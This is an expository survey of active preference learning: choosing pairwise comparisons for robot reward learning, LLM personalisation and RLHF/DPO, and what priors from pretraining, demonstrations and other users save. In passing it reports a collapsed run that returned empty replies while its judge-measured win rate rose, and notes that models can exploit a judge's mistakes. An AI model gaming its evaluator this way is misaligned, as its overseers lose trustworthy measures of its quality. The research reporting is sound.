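A learner gains less from a copy of a question it has already asked, and the Gaussian formula shows how much less. Suppose the best question has p = 0.5 and V = 4, and so gives 0.5 bits. Either answer reduces the variance to about 2, so an exact copy would then add only 0.29 bits. A question with the same p and V about something unrelated would still add 0.5. Because the formula gives the same new variance for both answers, the learner can calculate it before asking. It can pick one question, reduce the variance as if the answer had arrived, and then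 pick the next.

Bıyık and colleagues (2024) calculated that finding the best batch of 10 questions from a shortlist of 200 would mean checking about 22 quadrillion combinations. They compared several approximations. One groups the shortlist into clusters and takes a question from the middle of each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar remaining questions and discards the less informative one.

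Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. In its simplest form, a pair of questions with information gains q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, between 0 and 1, has a weight of

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

A pair of nearly identical questions with gains of 0.8 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 has a weight of 0.04. Replacing the second question with one that has a gain of only 0.5 bits but a similarity of 0.1 to the first raises the pair's weight to 0.16. The method builds its batch one question at a time, each time adding the question that most increases the weight of the whole set.

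In simulations of five robot tasks with batches of ten questions, this method learned fastest in four, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth. Taking the top-scoring questions performed worst overall. Choosing each question took about three seconds, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for the one-at-a-time method. Part of that gap arose because the slower method searched a continuous range of movements, while the batch methods chose from a ready-made list. A learner that searched the same list again after every answer would need fewer answers than the batch method, but Bıyık and colleagues judged this too slow for a person waiting for the next question. They suggest using small batches at first, when each answer changes the learner's beliefs most, and larger ones as learning slows.

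## Where does prior knowledge come from, and how many comparisons does it save?

Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so a learner that already asks well can save more questions only by starting with fewer bits to learn. This saving can be large in ranking. A learner that considers all 1,000! orders of 1,000 options equally likely needs 8,529.4 bits to identify the right one, which takes at least 8,530 answers.

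People's preferences follow patterns. Someone who likes one quiet hotel by the sea will probably like similar ones, so a learner given information about which options are alike can rule out nearly all possible rankings of the options before it collects any comparisons.

### Options on a known map

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) worked out how many comparisons this knowledge saves. They assumed that each option has a known position in a d-dimensional space, and that the person has an ideal point in that space and always prefers the option closer to it.

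Suppose a traveller wants to leave as close as possible to some ideal time, and the flights depart at 6:00, 8:00, 10:00 and 14:00. If the traveller picks 8:00 over 10:00, the ideal time must be before 9:00, the midpoint. The midpoints between 14:00 and each of the other three flights are all later than 9:00, so the traveller must prefer all three to the 14:00 flight. That leaves only two of the six pairs to ask about. Four flights can be ranked in 24 ways, but only 7 of them are possible when the traveller prefers flights closer to an ideal time. Three questions are therefore always enough, compared with up to five for a learner that knows nothing about the times.

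In two dimensions, the midpoint becomes a line separating the places closer to one option from those closer to the other. The lines for all the pairs cut the map into regions, and each region gives one order of the options. With n options in d dimensions, the number of regions is roughly n^(2d) / (2^d × d!) for large n, which is tiny compared with the n! possible orders.

| What the learner knows about the 1,000 options | Possible orders | Minimum number of comparisons |
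|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000! | 8,530 |
| Positions in 10 dimensions | 2.5 × 10⁵⁰ | 168 |
| Positions in 2 dimensions | 125 billion | 37 |
| Positions in 1 dimension | 499,501 | 19 |

Their algorithm takes the options in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked. It asks the person about a pair only if the pair's dividing line crosses the region where the person's ideal point could still be. Otherwise, it infers the result from earlier answers. The region shrinks as answers accumulate, so with k options already ranked, the chance that any one comparison needs an answer falls in proportion to 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the average number of answers needed for the new option is proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n is roughly the logarithm of n, and the average total for n options in d dimensions is of the order of d log n. For 1,000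 options in 10 dimensions, that is about 100 times a constant.

The proof does not determine the constant, but in simulations with 100 options the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions. The result is an average over all possible orders, and in two or more dimensions an unlucky arrangement can require at least n − 1 questions. The map rules out fewer orders as dimensions are added, and at n − 1 dimensions it rules out none.

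A learner that asks random questions loses almost all of this advantage if it needs the exact order. In 10 dimensions, it would have to compare at least 93% of the pairs, or some 466,000, to have even a 50% chance of finding that order. For most purposes, random questions work better than this suggests, because the last pairs to be settled are near-ties. Jamieson and Nowak also show that a learner that correctly ranks a random sample of m options can place the rest so that the expected share of misordered pairs is on the order of d/m².

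A person may repeat a mistake when asked the same question again, so a second version of the algorithm checks a doubtful pair indirectly. It compares both options with others that probably lie between them and takes a vote. Jamieson and Nowak tested this version on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, using a map they had built from the same judgements. It requested 14.5% of the comparisons with a two-dimensional map and 18.5% with a three-dimensional one. The resulting orders did not match people's judgements on 31% and 29% of pairs, respectively. The maps did not match on 23% and 21%, so most of the error came from the prior knowledge, and skipping questions added eight percentage points.

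### Demonstrations before questions

Few learners start with much prior knowledge, but many can gain some by watching the person do the task. The person decides what to show in a demonstration, whereas the learner decides what to ask in a comparison. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a robot that will get both should collect the demonstrations first.

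The eight-amount flight example shows why. Suppose the assistant can ask one question and can also read an old expense record, which shows whether the traveller values an hour at more or less than $40. If it reads the record first, four amounts remain. It can then ask about $20 or $60, whichever splits those four, and it gains 2 bits in total. If it asks first, its best question is about $40. The record then gives it no new information, so it gains only 1 bit.

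In general, the total information is the amount in the demonstration plus the amount that the answers add to it:

I(W; D, answers) = I(W; D) + I(W; answers | D)

where D is the demonstration. The person would show the same thing at any time, so the first term doesn't depend on the order. The second term can be larger when the learner already has D, because it can then avoid questions that D has answered. This argument is watertight for a single question. For a series of questions chosen greedily it usually holds but isn't guaranteed, since a series chosen with less information can occasionally turn out to be the better plan.

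In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught a robot as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. One demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. The simulations used volume removal to choose the comparisons, so the saving might be smaller with a method that chooses better ones.

When Bıyık and colleagues added the demonstration after the questions instead of before them, learning was slightly but consistently slower. Leaving the demonstration out slowed learning much more, especially in the early rounds.

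More demonstrations didn't always help. With the robot arm, three produced slower learning than one, though still faster learning than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, because the arm is hard to control and several imperfect examples can make the robot confident in the wrong reward function. The designer can limit the damage by choosing how far to trust a demonstration. Their update multiplies the probability of each reward function by e^(βR), where R is the reward that function gives to the demonstrated movement. At β = 0.02, a function that scores the movement 10 points higher than a rival gains 22% in relative odds. At β = 0.2, its relative odds rise more than sevenfold. (They used the lower value in most experiments and the higher one where the demonstration was known to be free of control errors.)

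Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed training. For some participants, the robot trained on demonstrations alone learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it never reached for the goal. The participants did not find the mixed method easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison.

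The method also assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the person cares about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested the method with one feature missing. In the test, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and 10 comparisons to a robot whose model included only two of the relevant features. The robot's performance fell as it received more answers, because it treated choices based on the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

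### Choosing the kind of question

Instead of following a fixed order, a learner can calculate which kind of help it needs next. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) let a simulated robot choose among a demonstration, a comparison, a correction to a movement it has just made, and a yes-or-no rating of one movement. The robot estimates the information gain of each by treating every reply as a choice from a set. A comparison has only two options, so the reply can carry at most one bit, whereas a demonstration is a choice among all the movements the person could have made, and picking one out of 1,000 could in principle provide almost 10 bits.

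The best type of feedback to ask for changed as the robot learned. In three of the four test problems, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though it occasionally asked for more demonstrations in the moon-landing task. In the fourth, where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 rounds and comparisons after that. This is probably because a robot with a good idea of what the person wants can predict what they would demonstrate, so it learns little from seeing it, but it can still construct a pair of movements that separates the remaining possibilities.

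If the robot always starts from the same position, a second demonstration will look much like the first and add little. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that their robot had its clearest advantage in this situation. When they assigned each kind of help a cost, from 20 for a demonstration down to 5 for a yes-or-no rating, the robot asked for more ratings.

On average, choosing the kind of question worked better than using a single kind or following the fixed plan of three demonstrations and then comparisons. But the fixed plan chose its comparisons by volume removal, so it may have done worse partly because its questions were worse. The teachers were simulated, and the values assigned to a person's effort were only examples.

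### Experience with other tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers already has most of what it needs to judge attempts at opening a door. The number of comparisons required was the greatest obstacle to training robots with neural-network reward models, and *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used such prior knowledge to reduce it. PEBBLE, the leading method at the time, started each task from scratch and needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

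They first trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks using meta-learning, which looks for weights that can be fitted to any one of those tasks with a few small adjustments. Ordinary training would instead look for weights that fit the ten tasks as well as possible without further adjustment. For a new task, the model starts from the meta-learned weights and adjusts to the person's answers. After every new batch, it returns to the starting weights and fits all the answers again, which worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

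On six unseen tasks with simulated answers, the method matched PEBBLE's usual performance with about a twentieth of the comparisons. The drawer task still took 1,250, which is a lot for one person. These counts exclude the comparisons from the ten earlier tasks, which a computer generated from reward functions that researchers had already written. A project without such functions would have to collect the earlier comparisons itself, though only once.

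With real people answering, PEBBLE could not learn to close a window. The pretrained model led the robot to handle objects early in training, so the two clips in a pair looked different enough for people to judge. In this case, prior knowledge reduced the number of answers needed and made them more informative.

Pretraining could also hinder learning. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress on that task. The pretrained model rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first, which the task didn't require. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

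### Experience with other people

A chatbot with many users can similarly draw its prior knowledge from other users instead of other tasks. The crudest way is to fit one reward model to everyone's answers and use it for each new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the flaw with one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones. A shared reward model averages their answers, gives both kinds of reply about the same score and satisfies neither user.

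Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, keep what people have in common and leave the rest open. Their method, PReF, assumes that every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base functions:

r(reply) = λ₁φ₁(reply) + λ₂φ₂(reply) + … + λ_Jφ_J(reply)

The system learns the base functions φ once, from many users' answers to the same questions. One function might measure how formal a reply is and another how long it is. A new user only has to give enough answers to determine the J weights λ on these functions. In one test with 40 answers per user, using more than six base functions brought little improvement, so the system needs to learn only about six numbers to capture a new user's taste.

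To choose a question, PReF finds the direction in which its estimate of the weights is most uncertain, then generates two replies that differ as much as possible in that direction. This maximises V in the Gaussian formula but ignores the factor p(1 − p). Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

The saving from the prior was much larger than the saving from the choice of questions. Compared with training a separate reward model for each user, PReF reached the same accuracy with about 25 times fewer answers. Five answers were enough to beat the shared reward model. Against two other methods that also learn from a population, the margin was much smaller. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the personalised reply to the original one, for simulated users:

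| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL, which feeds the user's answers to a network that infers a profile | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL, which gives each user an ideal point on a learned map | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PAL makes the same assumption as Jamieson and Nowak but also has to learn the map. VPL matches PReF after five answers but stops improving after ten.

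Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to the default reply from GPT-4o, then a leading model, 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base functions were learned entirely from language models playing 84 invented users, each defined by two traits such as a liking for short replies. Even this simple population helped with real people, which is encouraging, though base functions learned from real users might do better. Learning them that way would take a new kind of dataset, since most existing ones rarely show the same pair of replies to many people.

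*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a more recent system that needs no comparisons from a new user. It reads the person's past writing, such as product reviews, generates 64 candidate texts and picks the one that seems closest to what that person would write. It matched VPL and beat PReF and PAL on three datasets, although those methods had each user's labelled comparisons to learn from.

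The test used a version of ROUGE to measure overlap with the user's own text. That is a reasonable target for an assistant that drafts reviews in someone's name. It is a weaker guide to which replies the person would want from a chatbot, since people don't necessarily want a chatbot to write the way they do.

### Language models as a source of priors

People can also say what they want, and a language model can turn their words into a prior for another learner. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) tried this in *MAPLE* with a route planner that scores roads on ten qualities, including speed, safety and scenery. A user might say that they are taking the family for an unhurried weekend drive in the countryside. The language model uses this description to suggest several sets of weights for the qualities. The farther a possible set of weights is from these suggestions on average, the lower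 the prior probability the planner gives it. Comparisons between routes then update the prior.

The comparisons are meant to correct the language model, which can misread an instruction or misjudge how strongly to weight something. They mainly corrected the weighting. The instructions alone nearly settled the ratios between the weights. The comparisons hardly changed those ratios and mostly adjusted the overall size of the weights, which in the Bradley-Terry formula determines how decisively the person chooses.

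In a second simulation, a household robot had to learn which objects and places to avoid. B-REX, a method that used comparisons alone, predicted 82% of unseen choices after five answers. With a prior from Mistral 7B, a small open model, accuracy was 92%. The prior may explain only part of the difference, because the simulated users in this test also named the quality that had decided each choice. In the route planner, the prior's advantage shrank as answers accumulated, as one would expect, since enough evidence outweighs any reasonable prior.

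A poor prior from GPT-4o-mini made the household robot behave much worse than B-REX, although it predicted choices about as well. Its behaviour fell short of ideal by 3.90, compared with 1.40 for B-REX, because GPT-4o-mini gave badly wrong weights for some instructions. All of these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

A learner can also use an instruction to determine what to ignore. In Jamieson and Nowak's setting, if a language model can infer from the instruction that only two of ten dimensions matter to a user, the minimum number of comparisons needed to rank 1,000 routes falls from 168 to 37. But if a third dimension also matters and the model wrongly discards it, the learner will misinterpret the user's answers, like the robot with the missing feature.

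How much a description helps depends on how well people describe themselves. Mahmud and colleagues designed the instructions in their tests to match the simulated users' true weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used descriptions that real people had written of how they wanted a chatbot to behave. When the chatbot received these as instructions, a judge model preferred its replies to the standard ones 62% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, reached 77% after five comparisons and 80% after ten. Language models supplied many of the preferences in that dataset, so this isn't a clean test of real people either, but it suggests that comparisons can reveal preferences that a person's own description leaves out.

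Mahmud and colleagues also used a language model to predict which questions a person would be able to answer. Their simulated users could answer about 64% of all the route questions, but only 43% of those the planner scored highest, because it tended to favor close calls. When Gemini 1.5 Pro went through the top-scoring questions and picked the first one it judged answerable, the share rose to 58%. Such a filter helps only if the share of answerable questions it accepts plus the share of unanswerable ones it rejects exceeds 100%, the total that random guessing would give. Mistral 7B had supplied a good prior about what users wanted, but its total was only 95%, so it was no use for predicting which questions they could answer.

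## Does choosing comparisons still pay once a language model has been pretrained?

Pretraining already gives a language model a lot of information about the replies it compares and some about what people like, so many comparisons may add little. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether choosing comparisons is still worthwhile. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reported matching ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels and attributed part of the improvement to selection.

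Both groups trained their models online, meaning the model writes new replies as it learns and the comparisons are between those replies. In offline training, engineers collect all the comparisons beforehand, using replies from the starting model.

### No advantage over random choice

Oh and colleagues used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each of the three tasks. The labels came from three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the strong Skywork, and Beaver, which specialises in safety) and three versions of GPT-5.

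The selection rule came from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model is least sure what to write. Among these, it picks the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO gives a reply:

implicit reward = c × log(probability of the reply under the current model / its probability under the starting model)

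where c is a constant. Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that if the model is confident about a pair and turns out to be wrong, it has a lot to correct. In their own tests, on models with about a billion parameters and with GPT-4 as the judge, the approach improved win rates by 1–6% on average.

Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to one from the same model before online training. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs:

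| Judge | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With two of the three judges, training on selected pairs left the model slightly worse than it started. Choosing pairs at random gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

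Selection also made each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds for random choice. This delay is a strong objection when a reward model supplies labels almost for free, but it matters less when a specialist has to read every pair.

Selection did seem to help Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa, but it changed by less than half a point with selected pairs. The averages fell so far because some of the random runs collapsed. In one run with Beaver, the model ended up returning only empty replies, yet its win rate still rose above 70%.

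However, the evidence that selection prevents collapse is weak. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points with both selected and random pairs. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With only three runs per setting, a single collapse can produce a difference of this size.

Oh and colleagues attribute the overall result to strong priors. In their view, a pretrained model needs little steering, and preference training mostly changes its style. They argue that its replies are already informative to compare, so random choice provides enough variety with almost no extra work. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly, because all four models had been extensively pretrained. They note that they tried only one selection rule, two datasets and models with up to 7 billion parameters, and that much larger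 models could behave differently.

### A tenth of the labels

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen replies, which form 120 possible pairs, and the system collected a preference judgment on one pair.

The system uses an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head predicts the chance that a given reply will be preferred, and the system selects the pair for which these predictions vary most. This takes into account how much higher each head scores one reply than the other, which a simple vote would not.

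They give examples of what this rule picks. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from fruit and vegetables is positive or negative. The heads vary least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing between the first pair would reveal almost nothing, as in the earlier case of comparing an option with itself. Another prompt asks for the reason behind a 1933 US order against hoarding gold. The least informative pair is nearly the same sentence twice, while the replies in the most informative pair reach the same conclusion but support it differently.

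With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. All the labels were simulated by sampling from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

The paper also projects a gain of 1,000 times, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This figure is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

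win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and then extended the curves. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the offline comparison. The projection is also sensitive to small errors. For the gain to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 2.0, the gain at a million labels would be 500.

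### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold saving has at least two causes, because the new system differs from offline RLHF in more than its choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Which model writes the replies | Which pair the system asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | A random pair |
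| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | A random two of sixteen replies |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The two on which the heads vary most |

The tenfold figure compares the first row with the last. The effect of selection is the difference between the last two rows, which differ little otherwise, apart from the extra heads. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves and credit both online training and selection with large gains, but they don't give a separate figure for selection. Part of the improvement came from stabilizing online training. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

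The random method in Oh and colleagues' experiments corresponds to the third row, so they tested only what selection adds to online training. They found no consistent benefit, while Asghari and colleagues found a benefit of unstated size.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Instead of choosing among finished pairs, their method adds a bonus during training that encourages the model to write replies unlike those in earlier comparisons. Over three rounds, ordinary online DPO raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 62.4% to 72.5% on one test and from 78.1% to 91.2% on another. With the bonus, the final win rates were 1.6 points higher on both tests, at 74.1% and 92.8%.

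The bonus helped more on programming problems, where the better program was the one that passed more tests. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of the medium-difficulty problems before training, 14.5% after ordinary online DPO and 18.8% with the bonus. The model had much more to learn about programming than about style, which may be why exploration helped.

### The two selection rules measure different things

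The rule that Oh and colleagues tested and the one that Asghari and colleagues used can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. Suppose a reward model with 100 heads scores three pairs of replies. On the first pair, every head gives the two replies the same score. On the second, every head scores reply A four points above reply B. On the third, half the heads score A four points higher and the other half score B four points higher.

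| Pair | Gap in average score | Variance of the predicted choice | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads score the replies equally | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| All heads favour A by four points | 4 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half favour A and half favour B | 0 | 0.23 | 0.87 bits |

A rule that picks the largest gap selects the second pair, from which the learner learns nothing if the heads' uncertainty estimates are accurate, whereas the rule based on variance selects the third.

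The largest-gap rule makes sense only if the model is often confident and wrong. In DPO, the size of the correction from an answer depends on two factors: how differently the network represents the two replies, and 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. For a pair the model considers a toss-up, the second factor is always 0.5. For a pair it predicts with 98% confidence, the factor is 0.02 if the prediction is right and 0.98 if it is wrong. If such predictions are right 98% of the time, the factor averages 0.04. The average would reach 0.5 only if they were wrong half the time. Muldrew and colleagues expected the rule to help most early in training, when the model's predictions are often wrong.

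The implicit reward also leaves out most of what the model learned in pretraining. The current model and the starting model are identical when training begins, so the formula scores every reply zero. Any later difference between them comes from training on the comparisons. The rule therefore doesn't measure whether the pretrained model could already have predicted the answer, so its failure is weak evidence that pretraining had made the questions redundant. The first stage does use pretrained knowledge, but it measures uncertainty about how to word a reply rather than about which reply a person would prefer.

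*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the two-stage rule that picks the pairs the model is least certain about. A model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.5% to 39.4% after four rounds with this rule, compared with 34.6% with random choice. On harder competition problems, the rule had no advantage in the first round.

### Other differences between the experiments

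In DPO, each labelled pair is both a question for the labeller and a training example for the policy, so the choice of pair has to serve both purposes. Asghari and colleagues separated the two by using the labelled pair to train a reward model, which then scores the other replies. The policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen replies, which need no extra labels. They also tried training the policy without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

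Asghari and colleagues also had up to 200,000 prompts on a wide range of subjects, while Oh and colleagues had 10,000 per task. If a model mainly needs to adjust its style, a modest number of random comparisons may be enough, so choosing them would not reduce the number needed by much. With a wider range of prompts, there is probably more to learn from comparisons. Neither group varied the range of prompts while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

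Neither group used labels from people. The simulated answers in the DeepMind study followed a single reward function and the Bradley-Terry formula, the same assumptions built into the reward model, so the results may overstate the benefit of choosing comparisons. In the robot experiments of Zhou and Bıyık described earlier, choosing questions stopped helping when the labels came from a real crowd. Both language-model studies also measured win rates with the judge that had supplied the labels, so a model could score well by exploiting that judge's mistakes. Oh and colleagues checked for this with separate benchmarks, but Asghari and colleagues reported only win rates.

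### Do strong priors leave selection little to do?

Older research on images and text suggests that pretraining can make a model better at choosing which examples to have labeled. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with and without pretraining and obtained labels for the examples each classifier was least confident about.

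In one task, the model had to distinguish land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training photos the background matched the bird, so a model could do well by looking only at the background. A labeled photo of a land bird over water shows whether the label depends on the bird or the background. The pretrained model chose these mismatched photos far more often than random choice would have. Random choice needed five times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, and 1.3 to 1.8 times as many on three other tasks. Without pretraining, selection made no difference or did harm.

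Tamkin and colleagues found a likely reason in the networks' internal features. A simple linear classifier separated the birds and backgrounds much better with features from the pretrained network than with features from an untrained one. A model that can't tell the bird from the background can't recognise that a mismatched photo is ambiguous. The amount of pretraining data also mattered. On photos from wildlife cameras, a network pretrained on fewer images failed to beat random choice, while two networks pretrained on more images did beat it.

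*Plex* (2022) similarly reports that pretrained image models needed 20–30% fewer labels when they chose their own examples. The benefit may not carry over when one model chooses examples for another. In *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), a pretrained network chose images for a network trained from scratch, and this made the results worse for most amounts of data. The reason may be that the examples a pretrained network finds difficult are not the ones an untrained network needs.

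The example pairs from Asghari and colleagues suggest that language models benefit in the same way. The researchers picked those pairs using the reward model before it had been trained on any labels. Its heads still had random weights, but the language model beneath them had been pretrained. The language model presumably represented "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." in nearly the same way, so every head gave them similar scores.

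A strong prior can therefore reduce what there is to learn and still make selection more useful. Suppose a learner without pretraining would gain 0.5 bits from each of 100 comparisons. Selection is useless because every comparison is equally informative. Now suppose pretraining makes 95 of them redundant and leaves the other five at 0.5 bits. A random comparison then yields 0.025 bits on average, and a well-chosen one yields 20 times as much. If pretraining had instead reduced all 100 to 0.025 bits, selection would again be useless. The benefit of selection depends on how unevenly the remaining uncertainty is spread and whether the learner can tell where it is.

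These image experiments are only indirect evidence about preferences, because people often disagree about which of two replies is better, whereas a photo of a bird has a clear correct label. The only text task in the study by Tamkin and colleagues, predicting star ratings from product reviews, also showed the smallest saving, and average accuracy improved by about one percentage point.

A model can also use its prior to label some comparisons itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), the model trains on its own predicted label when it is confident about a pair. Xu and colleagues use a similar method for mathematics problems, in which the model solves each problem several times and treats its most common answer as the preferred one. The method requests labels when the answers disagree, and also for some problems where the answers agree but the problem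 looks unlike those the model is known to have solved correctly.

They prove that if the labels the model gives itself are wrong at random with probability ε < ½, adding them reduces the trained policy's shortfall by a factor of at least

√(1 + (number of self-labels / number of checked labels) × (1 − 2ε)²)

With 1,000 checked labels and 4,000 self-labels that are 10% wrong, the factor is 1.9. On the school problems, this method reached 43.6% after four rounds, compared with 39.4% from selection alone. On the competition problems, the model solved only 4.6% at the start, so it could hardly produce reliable labels from its own answers. There the method scored 8.5% after the first round, compared with 11.4% for random choice.

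### Choosing comparisons for reward models

The case for choosing comparisons is clearest when the learner has no prior. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden scores and gave the learner no description of the items. Their best method, which ran a tournament that paired items whose result was hard to predict, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform it.

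Selection can also help when the reward model starts from a pretrained language model. *Reviving The Classics* compared eight selection rules on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the same Anthropic dataset as Oh and colleagues. D-optimal design, which selects pairs with varied features and uncertain outcomes, gave the best results and varied least between runs. It did better than picking the pairs with the largest predicted gap, which is the second stage of the rule Oh and colleagues tested. The paper likens a pair with a large gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

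In these tests, D-optimal design also worked better when the system retrained more often, after batches as small as 125 labels. Comparing replies to different prompts made every rule more efficient. The paper suggests that D-optimal design succeeds because the pretrained features are already close to what a simple weighted sum needs. These labels also came from reward models instead of people.

Other recent work also finds that choosing pairs at random wastes labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about learning which language model should answer which prompt.

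*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that D-optimal design still selects some unnecessary comparisons, because it considers how uncertain a reward difference is but not whether the better reply is already clear. Suppose the learner's confidence range for the reward difference is 1 to 5 for one pair and −0.3 to 0.7 for another. The first range is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so the better reply is already clear. The paper's rule scores each pair by the distance from the estimate to the edge of the range, minus the absolute value of the estimate. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule selects the second.

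The advantage can be large in theory. The paper considers d independent pairs, where one pair has a small reward difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs d/ε² labels, while the new rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200. The paper also reports better label efficiency on real preference data.

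The rule is meant to predict the winner of every pair, including near-ties. Settling a near-tie may have little decision value, since choosing the slightly worse reply does little harm. The paper does not establish how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how a system can seek out uncertainty and still choose the wrong comparisons. Some exploration methods favour answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a reference answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one good and two equally poor, and the reference is the good one, which the system hasn't tried yet. Both poor answers then look uncertain, so the system generates them and compares them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

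Li and Yan prove that one such method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way. It stays stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to the constant that holds the model close to its starting point. At a ratio of 10, this is about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed starting model can fail too. If that model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the result is predictable. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous round, so the standard of comparison rises as the model improves. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, though only for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers.

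## Can a comparison with an obvious answer still teach a model?

Training a language model on preferences usually involves several learners, which differ in what they have already learned. The reward model learns to predict which reply an annotator or judge model will pick, while the policy learns to write replies that get picked. A comparison can be redundant for the reward model while the policy is still writing the losing kind of reply, because recognizing the better reply doesn't require the ability to write it.

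Suppose a reward model is certain that a correct summary scores four points more than one with an invented fact. A person's choice between the two has an information gain of zero. Training on the pair could still improve a policy that invents a fact in every third summary, because information gain measures only what the choice reveals about people's preferences, while the policy also learns from the two texts.

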